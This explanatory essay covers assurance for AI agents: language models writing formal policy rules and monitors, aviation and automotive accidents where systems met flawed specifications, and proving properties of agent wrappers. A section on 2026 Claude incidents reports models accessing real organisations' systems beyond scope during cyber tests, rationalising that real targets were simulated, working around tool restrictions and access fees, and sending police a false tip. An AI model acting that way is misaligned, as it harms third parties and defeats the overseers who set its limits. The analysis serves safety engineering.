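Formal rules take time to write by hand. Mondl and colleagues worked with an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent, and earlier researchers had hand-coded checks for only 23 of those rules. Language models can now write formal rules for a few cents each, but it is difficult to tell whether a generated rule means the same as the prose it is based on.

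Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, write rules for an agent that controls a robot arm. They gave o1 25 of 250 hazardous tasks as examples and tested its ten rules on the rest. They report 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall. Precision normally means the share of blocked actions that were hazardous, and recall means the share of hazardous actions that the rules blocked. However, the paper also describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases caught, which is the definition of recall. The rules therefore missed either about 4% or about 29% of the hazards, depending on which reading is correct.

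The individual mistakes are easier to interpret. A rule about misplacing lit candles did not check whether the robot was picking up a lit candle. Another allowed a kettle full of wine to be put on a stove. The rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering a plant. In a separate test with self-driving cars, o1 had to write a speed limit for fog and rain, but wrote one that applied only in the fast lane.

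For a monitor, low recall is usually worse than low precision. A customer whose refund is wrongly blocked complains, and somebody can correct the rule, but a forbidden refund that the rule misses is paid out and the record looks normal. A fixed rule will also miss the same case every time, and people will repeat whatever gets through, so with 71% recall the retailer should not expect to stop 71% of fraud.

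Poor precision can also cause harm, because a monitor catches no violations once it is switched off. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off protections that block too much legitimate work.

Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules from the retail policy, a list of tools and a worked example. An agent running under these rules complied with the policy in every test and completed 42.11% of its tasks, the same results as under the handwritten rules. However, the simulated customers in this experiment were all cooperative.

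The paper prints both versions of a rule governing access to a customer's profile. The handwritten version requires the requested profile to belong to the customer the agent has just looked up. The model's version, as printed, requires a successful lookup but then accepts any customer ID. Someone seeking another person's address would quickly discover the difference, but the test could not reveal it because a cooperative customer asks only for her own profile.

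The model's version is also much longer, with conditions on six other tools. Kamath and colleagues regard both versions as correct and the additions as redundant. The six conditions are joined by "or", and each is automatically true if the agent never uses the tool it concerns, so an agent that never cancels an order satisfies the whole group. A reviewer could easily mistake the longer version for a more cautious one.

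Newer models make very few formal mistakes. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5.5 translate 607 policies for coding agents, and all of them compiled, with only two needing a second attempt. Each translation cost about three cents, compared with a rough estimate of $11 for an engineer. They then tested a sample of 38 rules, translated by Claude Opus 4.6 instead, on 114 recorded violations. The rules detected 77.2% of the violations, and 94.7% after the model had seen the missed cases and revised its rules once. Because the revised rules were tested on the same violations that prompted the revisions, the second figure shows that the rules are easy to repair once somebody knows what they missed, but not how well they would detect new violations.

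*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports the same gap between valid rules and correct ones. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for the whole field. They also give the lowest certainty rating to seven of their nine main findings, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

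A high blocking rate can be misleading too. Mondl and colleagues used one model to write Cedar rules, conventional software to find contradictions and rules with no effect, and another model to judge whether the rules' meaning was right. They then replayed recorded runs of the medical agent. On ordinary tasks with no attacker, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record. Many of these blocks may have been correct, since the policy required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing. But the experiment didn't measure whether the agent could still do its job, and a rule forbidding all writing would have blocked 100% of these runs.

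Two recent proposals leave less to the language model. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the model only fills in a small fixed template, and a conventional compiler builds the rule from it. The researchers judge each rule by whether it matches the original sentence, whereas earlier work usually looked for an exact match with one annotator's version. In *VEPA* (2026), a model studies an agent's traces and proposes changes to the rules, but conventional checks and a replay of earlier cases determine whether they are adopted. Replay would catch a new rule that broke something the old rules handled correctly, but it would catch the profile error above only if somebody had already recorded an attempt to exploit it. For a tool that can reveal an address, someone who knows the retailer's business still has to read the rule, preferably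 alongside examples of what it would allow.

### Duties that resist formal statement

Some of the retailer's requirements do not fit any of these forms. The policy forbids the agent to make up information, and a monitor can check a price in a reply against the order record, but honesty also covers what the agent leaves out. Under the policy, a customer cannot exchange delivered shoes for a shirt, but she can return the shoes. An agent that tells her only that she cannot make the exchange has said nothing false and broken no ordering rule, but she is left with shoes she does not want.

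Care and proportion are also hard to write as checkable rules. Tool calls don't show whether the agent noticed that a customer was distressed, or whether three rounds of identity checks were excessive for a question about delivery times.

Koch (2026) accepts this limit in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, arguing that requirements such as fairness and proportionality need judgement in context and that fixed rules would oversimplify them. A rule suits a monitor when the relevant facts are visible before the action, the rule leaves little to interpretation, and correcting the action afterwards would be too late. For a purchasing agent, a ban on unapproved suppliers and a requirement for human approval of purchases above €5,000 both meet these conditions. A duty to rank suppliers fairly does not, so Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review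 of exceptions.

Another option is to keep the vague term and formalise the reasoning around it. In *RVLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), experts define each term of a rule in plain language. For example, Singapore's ban on chewing gum in railway premises becomes "if a person is on the railway, that person is not chewing gum". A language model reads a text and judges whether each part of the rule is true, false or unknown, and conventional software draws the conclusion. A retailer could define "misleading" in this way and apply the definition to every reply. An auditor could then see which judgement led to which result, although a language model would still make those judgements. Zhang and colleagues do not expect complete sets of rules for open-ended subjects, and propose adding rules gradually where experts can state them.

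These answers are reasonable as long as developers keep track of the requirements that have no formal rule. In the medical example, the hand-coded checks reduced the measured violation rate to zero, but the researchers counted only violations of the 23 rules they had coded, not the other 65. A standard could require developers to list every clause of the prose policy next to the rule, reviewer or audit responsible for it. A buyer told that an agent had no violations could then check how much of the policy that result covered.

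## Harm from systems that met their specification

A policy can be wrong even if a rule, reviewer or audit checks compliance with every clause. More rigorous checking doesn't solve this, because monitors, tests and mathematical proofs all compare behaviour with the specification. For example, a proof that the refund agent obeys the faulty gift-card rule would only confirm that the agent behaves in a way the retailer never wanted.

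A system can meet its specification and still cause harm. This is probably the most serious objection to basing assurance on specifications and monitors, and it long predates AI agents. Aviation has some of the best-documented cases because accident investigators publish both what the designers required of the software and what it did.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing countered this with a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, describes how MCAS worked. In manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down if a sensor showed the wing meeting the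 air at too steep an angle. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

On 29 October 2018, one of the two sensors on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully corrected all but the last few of these movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another bad reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. In both accidents, the software did what Boeing had required for the reading it received.

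Boeing's engineers had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. They wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise the problem quickly, counter it with the ordinary controls and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure that disconnects the stabiliser motor. Boeing therefore classed the failure as "major", two classes below catastrophic.

Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, where the stabiliser moved as MCAS would have moved it but nothing else went wrong. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB compared the two accident crews with the crew that had landed the same Lion Air aircraft safely on its previous flight, and found that all three responded differently and none as Boeing had assumed.

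Boeing wrongly classed the failure as major rather than catastrophic, so the systems supporting MCAS had to meet far weaker requirements. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor, because no single failure may cause a catastrophe. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' final report, which found that a "major" rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. Boeing therefore did not have to do work that might have exposed the mistaken assumption behind the rating. It reconsidered the hazard in 2016, after revising MCAS to work at lower speeds, but kept the same rating after pilots tried the new version in the simulator.

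Boeing followed the standard process on this point. Its assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and DW reports that the Indonesian investigators told victims' families much the same. A separate weakness was that the FAA let Boeing's own staff do part of the checking. According to the NTSB, a joint study by the FAA and industry warned in 2002 that there was no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors when operating a particular design. The Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*), so the hazard classification was not the only cause.

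### The A320 at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people aboard died. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw published the official account, *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

The requirement was sensible. After landing, an airliner slows down partly by raising panels on the wings, called spoilers, and by redirecting engine thrust forwards. Doing either in the air could be disastrous. In 1991, a thrust reverser had opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed, and all 223 people aboard died. The A320's computers kept both systems locked until there was evidence that the aircraft was on the ground. The spoilers unlocked when there was weight on the landing gear on both sides or the wheels were turning at more than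 about 72 knots. The thrust reversers unlocked only when there was weight on both sides.

The designers had assumed that an aircraft would meet one of these conditions soon after landing. At Warsaw, the tower had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. They flew faster than usual, as the flight manual instructed, and banked into the expected crosswind. The aircraft touched down very lightly on its right wheels, and the wet runway kept the wheels from spinning up. The left landing gear did not compress enough to count as a landing, and according to the *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* this delayed the spoilers and reversers by about nine seconds. By then, the aircraft had passed the runway's midpoint.

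The commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes, but it also cited design features that limited their use of the brakes. Testers who checked the braking software against its requirements would have found nothing wrong. The manual's advice on windshear was reasonable too, but it worked badly with the software's definition of a landing. A software standard such as DO-178C starts from the aircraft system's requirements, so engineers have to find such a conflict earlier, when they analyse the whole aircraft and the way crews fly it. Relaxing the definition would have been unsafe because it would have made deployment in the air more likely.

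### ISO 21448 and harm without malfunction

Car makers met the same problem when they began to sell cars that brake and steer using cameras and radar. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cases that ISO 26262 leaves out, such as a radar that works as designed but misidentifies a steel plate in the road as a stopped car. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", which means avoiding harm caused by an incomplete specification or by technology that could not do what the situation required. It also covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, such as a driver falling asleep because the car appears to drive itself.

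The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, the developer can improve the function, restrict where it operates or warn the driver. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to deal with because nobody can list them. The developer looks for them through long road tests, simulation and tests of unusual combinations of conditions, then argues that the risk from those still undiscovered is acceptably low. The developer continues looking for them after the car goes on sale.

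Calling the risk acceptably low requires an acceptance criterion, which the developer sets and justifies, often by comparison with human drivers. An annex shows how to convert a limit on harm into a limit on the behaviour that causes it:

R = A / (P_E × P_C × P_S)

Here A is the acceptable rate of harm and R is the highest acceptable rate of the hazardous behaviour. P_E is the chance that the behaviour occurs where it could hurt somebody, P_C is the chance that nobody then prevents the accident, and P_S is the chance that the accident causes the harm in question.

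Suppose the developer accepts one injury per 100 million hours from cars that brake for no reason. Another car is following too closely in 5% of these events, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those cases, and 20% of the collisions injure someone. One needless braking in a thousand then causes an injury, so the car may brake needlessly no more than once in 100,000 hours. If 30% of drivers fail to avoid the collision, the limit tightens to about once in 300,000 hours. The limit therefore depends on evidence for the 10% figure, which is an assumption about how people respond to a machine's mistake. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots, and it proved wrong.

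A standard for agents could borrow much of this. A retailer could keep a register of conversations that led to harm even though the agent broke no rule, and could set a limit such as how many customers per year may lose money that way. Estimates of how often a scenario occurs transfer less well, because people repeat any wording that works on an agent, so a scenario that was rare during testing can become common within a day of its discovery.

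### Finding requirements that nobody wrote

Engineers usually look for missing requirements with hazard analysis, which starts from harm instead of the existing rules. In aviation, they may work down from a failure condition to the combinations of events that could cause it (fault tree analysis), or up from the failure of each part to its effects. Their findings become requirements for design, procedures and training.

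A newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, suits agents better because Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it for accidents in which every component worked. The analyst lists the actions a controller can take and asks whether each could cause harm if it is left out, taken in the wrong circumstances, taken too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stopped too soon or continued too long.

The retail policy already guards against the refund agent cancelling a stranger's order, but failing to cancel an order can also cause harm. For example, a customer who has fled a violent partner might ask the agent to stop a parcel that is on its way to the home they shared, with her new phone number on the label. The agent finds that the order is no longer "pending", so it follows the policy exactly by declining to cancel and offering a return after delivery. To prevent the harm, the retailer needs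 a new requirement, such as an urgent route to a person who can call the courier. A monitor that only blocks forbidden actions would never reveal this gap, because the harm came from inaction.

Hazard analysis is also limited because it depends on analysts imagining the right circumstances, and they can recognise a hazard but still misjudge it. Boeing's analysts identified unwanted MCAS activation as a hazard but did not anticipate how confusing the cockpit would be when it happened, and the requirements that followed were too weak.

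### The Claude incidents of 2026

Anthropic's reports on its own models show similar failures in agents. In September 2026, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice target. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts defined which systems the exercise covered.

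At first, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational errors. According to The Decoder, the company believed that a prompt clearly stating which systems were off-limits might have prevented them. In this view, the models behaved reasonably given a false assumption, much as the 737 MAX software did.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, concluding that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless in pursuing the task. The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers re-ran the model from points in the record with clearer evidence, it became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous.

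Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A better specification would probably have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so there was no false assumption about the connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model still went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. This suggests that correcting the statement about internet access would not have been enough, although the comparison isn't a controlled experiment.

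In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some on US government websites. In most of them, a model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some models reached data without the access token or fee that the owner required, and others got past limits on their web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) points out that the report does not give the total number of runs reviewed. Without that total, outsiders cannot tell how common the behaviour was.

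In an October case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip without working around any of its restrictions. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, it filled in the police tip form with an invented sighting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation. The developers had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. A false tip in a murder case is arguably destructive, but a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is so open to interpretation.

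### A false assumption, a missing rule and a rule met only in letter

These incidents involve different kinds of specification failure, which need different remedies. Some specifications relied on a false assumption, and their rules would have been adequate if the stated conditions had held. Examples are the assumptions about the pilots' response to MCAS, the landing gear at Warsaw and the isolation of the test network. Others lacked a rule forbidding the harmful act, even though the developers may have understood the situation correctly. The police tip is the clearest example. The September incidents involved both failures, because the prompts also lacked a rule on scope.

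The remaining kind is a rule met only in letter, where an action satisfies the wording and defeats the purpose. The refund rule that accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name would allow this. The models that got past the limits on their web tool seem to have done something similar, since the tool accepted their requests. (If an agent simply breaks a rule, the specification may be fine, and the problem is enforcement.)

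Developers can catch false assumptions by writing their assumptions into a contract and checking them while the system runs, provided the monitor can observe the relevant facts. For example, if a test network is supposed to have no internet connection, traffic to an outside address would show at once that it has one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a check, which flags unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

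The evidence must not come from the agent's account of its own situation. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated, which was the false assumption they were supposed to detect.

People can only monitor assumptions they know they are making, and some of those are easier to observe than others. The two sensors on the Lion Air aircraft disagreed throughout the flight. Boeing's revised MCAS checks the assumption that the sensor is right by comparing the two and staying off when they differ too much. No instrument can confirm that a startled crew will follow the correct procedure, so engineers have to test that assumption beforehand, with all the alarms sounding. A retailer can check how old its order data is every time the agent uses it,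 but it cannot directly observe whether the person who typed an email address owns that address.

Monitoring whether assumptions hold does little to address missing rules. Every stated assumption could have been true when Haiku 4.5 sent the tip. A hazard analysis might have found the missing rule if analysts had considered what harm a false entry on an arbitrary web page could do. Allowing only listed actions would have stopped the tip, but it could also have blocked useful work, because the model's task was to try things on web pages and many useful things there involve a form.

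Even when conditions are exactly as stated, an agent may find an action that a rule's wording permits but its purpose does not. The landing logic at Warsaw failed only when the weather and the crew's procedure combined badly, whereas an agent blocked by a restriction may keep trying other routes until one works. Developers can leave the agent less room by writing rules about effects. For example, if the retailer forbids refunds to any account that the customer did not own before the order, the agent cannot get around the rule by relabelling the payment method.

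## Proving and testing behaviour before deployment

When a specification is right, someone must still show that the system meets it. DO-178C and its counterparts require most of that evidence before release, and they rely on a method that works well for software written by people. Much of that method fails for a language model, but an agent also contains a good deal of ordinary code, for which the method still works.

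### From requirement to test

Under DO-178C, developers refine each system requirement into high-level software requirements, which describe what the program must do, and then into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them. If the refund system were avionics, a system requirement might be that customers get refunds only for goods they have returned. A high-level requirement would prohibit the program from issuing a refund before the warehouse has recorded the item. Low-level requirements would specify which database record to read and what to do if the database doesn't respond.

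Testers then write tests from the requirements, using normal inputs as well as abnormal ones such as a missing record. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain why they don't work from the code. A tester who starts from the code tends to accept whatever it does as the right answer, and cannot notice a requirement that the programmer forgot. (The tutorial covers DO-178B, the previous edition, but DO-178C kept this approach and the coverage rules below.)

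Tests based on requirements can miss code that nobody asked for. Suppose a programmer left in a shortcut that pays any refund on order 9999. No requirement mentions it, so no test would trigger it. Developers therefore record which parts of the code the tests exercise, a measure known as structural coverage. If some code never runs during testing, they have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

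The required test coverage depends on the software's level. At levels A to C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At levels A and B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Take a refund program that pays if A and (B or C), where A means that the item has arrived, B that the money is going to the original payment method, and C that it is going to the customer's own gift card. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

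| Test | A: item arrived | B: original method | C: own gift card | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A matters by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements* gives the general rule that *n* conditions need *n* + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. This saves only four tests with three conditions, but with 36 it means 37 tests instead of about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests per second. Decisions this large are rare, but Hayhurst and colleagues report two with 36 or more conditions among about 20,000 logical expressions from five airliner systems.

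Full coverage doesn't prove that the logic is right. Suppose the programmer misplaces a bracket and writes (A and B) or C. The program then pays a customer's gift card even if the item never arrived. Yet it gives the correct answer in all four tests, and those tests achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code too. If the tester replaces test 2 with a case where the item has not arrived and the customer asks for her gift card (A and B false, C true), the set is equally valid and catches the mistake. So even at level A, finding such mistakes depends a lot on which tests the tester chooses.

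ISO 26262 also has developers test software against its requirements and measure coverage. It highly recommends MC/DC at level D, its strictest, and a car maker that skips MC/DC at that level has to justify doing so. The looser IEC 62304 requires makers of class B and C software to verify each unit of code against acceptance criteria, but it lets them set the criteria and prescribes no coverage figure.

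### Proof in place of tests

A test shows that a program gave the right answer for one input, while a proof can cover every input. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with proofs. Developers no longer have to justify formal methods as an alternative to the normal route, according to *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a NASA project summary. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, described the requirement as being "at least as good as" a conventional approach.

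Airbus did this before the supplement existed. It replaced unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time, with unit proofs for some safety-critical software on the A380, as Jean Souyris and colleagues described in 2009. An engineer wrote down in logic what must be true when a function finished, then used a tool called Caveat to try to prove that the C code always made it true. The engineer investigated whatever the tool could not prove. For the refund program, a comparable property would be that the total refund never exceeds what the customer paid. The proof would cover every possible order, rather than the few hundred a tester might try.

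Without tests there is no coverage to measure, so DO-333 requires other evidence that the checking was thorough. Developers must show that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program contains no dead code or unintended data flows. They must still run some tests on the real computer, because a proof about source code assumes that the compiler and processor work properly.

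Different proof techniques suit different parts of a system. In *DO-333 case studies*, Cofer and Miller applied three of them to a flight guidance system with two channels. Theorem proving derives a property by logical steps. Model checking explores every state that a design can reach. Abstract interpretation calculates limits that a program's values will stay within, which can rule out errors such as division by zero. Cofer and Miller meant these to illustrate the evidence a developer could submit and did not attempt a complete certification.

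### Why neural networks break the chain

The program that runs a neural network is short and fairly ordinary. It multiplies its inputs by a long list of numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers. An engineer can trace that program to requirements and test it in the usual way. But the behaviour that matters comes from the weights, which training produces automatically and which don't trace to any requirement.

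Coverage also stops being informative. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100%. Even a customer message of "hello" could bring coverage of the refund agent's model to about 100%.

Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks with clear requirements. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 hidden neurons. One property was that the network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. This property was easy to express as a formula because each network had only five inputs, such as distance and speed. Large language models have billions of weights, and the refund agent's input is whatever a customer types. Even with unlimited computing power, the retailer would still need a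 formula that defines which messages come from a thief.

### Learning assurance and the draft standards

EASA has proposed a substitute called learning assurance. Developers must give good reasons to believe that they have found and fixed the mistakes made while training the model, and that the model performs well enough on inputs it has not seen. They trace each version of the model back to its data and training run, because they cannot trace weights to requirements.

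Bezzecchi and colleagues describe what this involves. Developers define the conditions in which the model will operate and collect data that represent them. For a camera system that finds runways, the data would have to include rain, glare and snow in realistic proportions. Developers keep separate data for training and testing, set performance targets, and check that small disturbances to an input don't change the result unacceptably. Finally, they show that nothing important changed when they moved the model from the training computers to the aircraft's hardware.

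EASA also wants a numerical bound on how much worse the model may do on new inputs. Such a bound is difficult to provide because theoretical bounds for large networks are usually too loose to be useful. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) cites critics who accept the general process but say that developers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and cannot verify others at all.

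EASA put these ideas into a proposed rule, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, partly to meet the European Union's AI Act, which imposes requirements on high-risk AI systems. The proposal is a general framework, and a second proposal is supposed to connect it to the rules for particular areas of aviation. As EASA explains in Halldale, models may learn only offline, and any update has to go through a controlled change process. The proposal covers supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and unsupervised learning, in which they don't. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, it leaves generative AI, including language models, for later. In September 2026, EASA was still describing the text as a proposal.

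The matching industry standard is late. EUROCAE and the American engineering body SAE are writing it together as ED-324 and ARP6983. Their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and set a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved the target to the third quarter. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still lists a draft due on 31 December 2026; an older copy of the page gave the end of 2025 for the standard. Guidance with worked examples should follow in mid-2027.

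The first issue will apply only up to level C and cover only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service. A later issue will add reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Developers usually train language models first to predict huge amounts of unlabelled text and then partly by reinforcement learning, so the first issue would not cover a refund agent built on one, even if it were used in an aircraft.

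Bezzecchi and colleagues report a different complaint from the FAA, which thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. The FAA would rather see measurements of that model, such as its expected error, the confidence in that estimate, and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. This matters for agents because most retailers rent their language model from a supplier and never see the training data. They could not produce the evidence EASA wants without the supplier's help, but they could make at least some of the measurements the FAA wants themselves.

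The car industry published its own document, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and it extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in road vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements for the component, analyse the data for gaps that could cause harm, test the model, and build an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It sets no general pass mark, so the developer of a pedestrian detector, for example, has to justify why its error rate is low enough.

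These documents organise the evidence better, but they don't restore what the older method provided. A developer who follows them can show that the data were suitable and the measured performance was good, and still be unable to explain why the model will behave correctly on an unusual input. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) says it cannot yet prescribe how to resolve the differences from ordinary software "without architectural mitigation", which means the designer has to put protection around the model.

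### Proving the code around the language model

In a refund agent, the language model reads messages and proposes actions. Conventional code does nearly everything else, including looking up orders, holding the passwords, controlling which tools are available and sending the payment. The code between the model and a tool, often called a wrapper, can block a call that breaks a rule. Developers can specify, test and prove properties of a wrapper much as Airbus did with flight software.

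*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* points out that model checking is difficult to use on agents because it needs a precise description of what the system can do next in each state, and no such description exists for a language model. Developers can get around this by assuming the worst case, in which the language model may request any available tool at any moment.

Suppose the refund wrapper tracks three facts: whether the agent has identified the customer, whether the item has arrived, and whether the refund has gone out. The wrapper pays only if the first two are true and the third is false. A model checker starts with all three false and tries every possible event, including a refund request at each stage. It finds that the system can reach five of the eight possible combinations. It cannot reach the three in which a refund has gone out to an unidentified customer,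 for an item that has not arrived, or both.

This result holds whichever language model the retailer uses and however a customer manipulates the model. It depends on the wrapper being the only way to reach the payment system and on the warehouse record being correct.

A more detailed model may reveal a flaw, because in real software, checking whether a refund has gone out and sending the money are separate steps. If an agent makes two refund calls at once, both may pass the check before either payment appears in the record, and the customer gets paid twice. Testers often miss mistakes that depend on timing, but a model checker tries every order of events. The retailer could fix the flaw by making the wrapper handle refunds for the same order one at a time. The policy in *τ²-Bench* already includes an instruction to make only one tool call at a time, but a proof cannot rely on the language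 model to follow it.

Permission rules are even easier to verify if each decision depends only on the current request. Software can compare two versions of a policy and report any request that the new version would allow and the old one would not. It can also prove, for example, that no rule lets the agent read a street address. Neither check covers what tools return, so the agent could still get the address from a shipping label returned by another tool. The analyst therefore also has to check what each tool's output contains.

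*VeriGuard* (2025) applies formal proof to the code that checks an agent's actions. The user describes a security requirement in plain language and answers clarifying questions. A language model then writes a policy function in ordinary program code, along with formal constraints that the function must satisfy. A verifier tries to prove that the function satisfies them, and the system revises the code if the proof fails. Once the agent is running, the function checks each proposed action before it takes effect.

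In AgentSpec, a bug in a hand-written function could cause the rule that calls it to fail. VeriGuard can prove that a function matches its constraints, but a language model writes both. If the model misread the policy as allowing any gift card, the proof would succeed and the money would still go to a stranger's card. VeriGuard's clarifying questions may catch this error if the user notices what is missing.

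Model checkers can also examine an agent's plan before the agent acts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023), Yunhao Yang and colleagues had a language model write step-by-step instructions for driving tasks such as turning at a traffic light. They converted each set of instructions into a state machine and combined it with a model of the traffic. A model checker then counted the safety rules that the plan satisfied in every situation the traffic model allowed. Yang and colleagues used these counts to retrain the language model, and the share of rules its plans satisfied rose from 60% to 90%.

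The improvement is large, but breaking a tenth of the safety rules would still be unacceptable in a human driver. For assurance, the checking is more useful than the retraining because an operator can reject any plan that fails. A plan that passes is shown to be safe only in the modelled traffic, so if the model contains no cyclists, the checker cannot detect that the plan would hit one.

### Testing what proof leaves out

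Proofs about the wrapper don't cover what the agent tells a customer, or whether it correctly took "go on then" as a yes, so developers have to test these with realistic conversations. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* describes a way to generate such tests from a structured description of an industry's rules. For each rule, the method creates at least one case where the agent should apply it and one where the agent should spot a violation. For numerical limits, it adds cases just above and below the threshold, which is also standard practice in testing conventional software.

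The pilot study produced 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare. The new method covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for the usual approach of inventing different types of user. Its advantage over asking a language model for test scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires tests for every requirement, so a test suite that missed more than half of them would not comply.

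Testing the whole agent can also expose faults in the ordinary code around the language model. A Vietnamese bank ran a screening agent alongside its normal process without letting it make decisions. The agent handled 27 new-customer cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A simulation found that a rule for converting names had dropped the accents from Vietnamese letters, a fault that improving the language model would not have fixed.

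A passed test is also weaker evidence for an agent than for conventional code. An agent may answer the same message differently on another run, so developers have to repeat each test, and a customer can always phrase a request in a way nobody tested. For a rule that must never fail, such as keeping addresses private, it is better to enforce the rule in code and prove that code correct than to test the model thousands of times.

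### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover the AI's effects on the world as well as the code around it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world. The proof could show only that the probability of harm stays below some limit.

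The refund wrapper is a small example, with a world model of only three facts and a few events. Its specification forbids refunds for items that have not arrived. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to do the same for far more powerful systems, including ones that act in the physical world, where the world model would be much harder to build.

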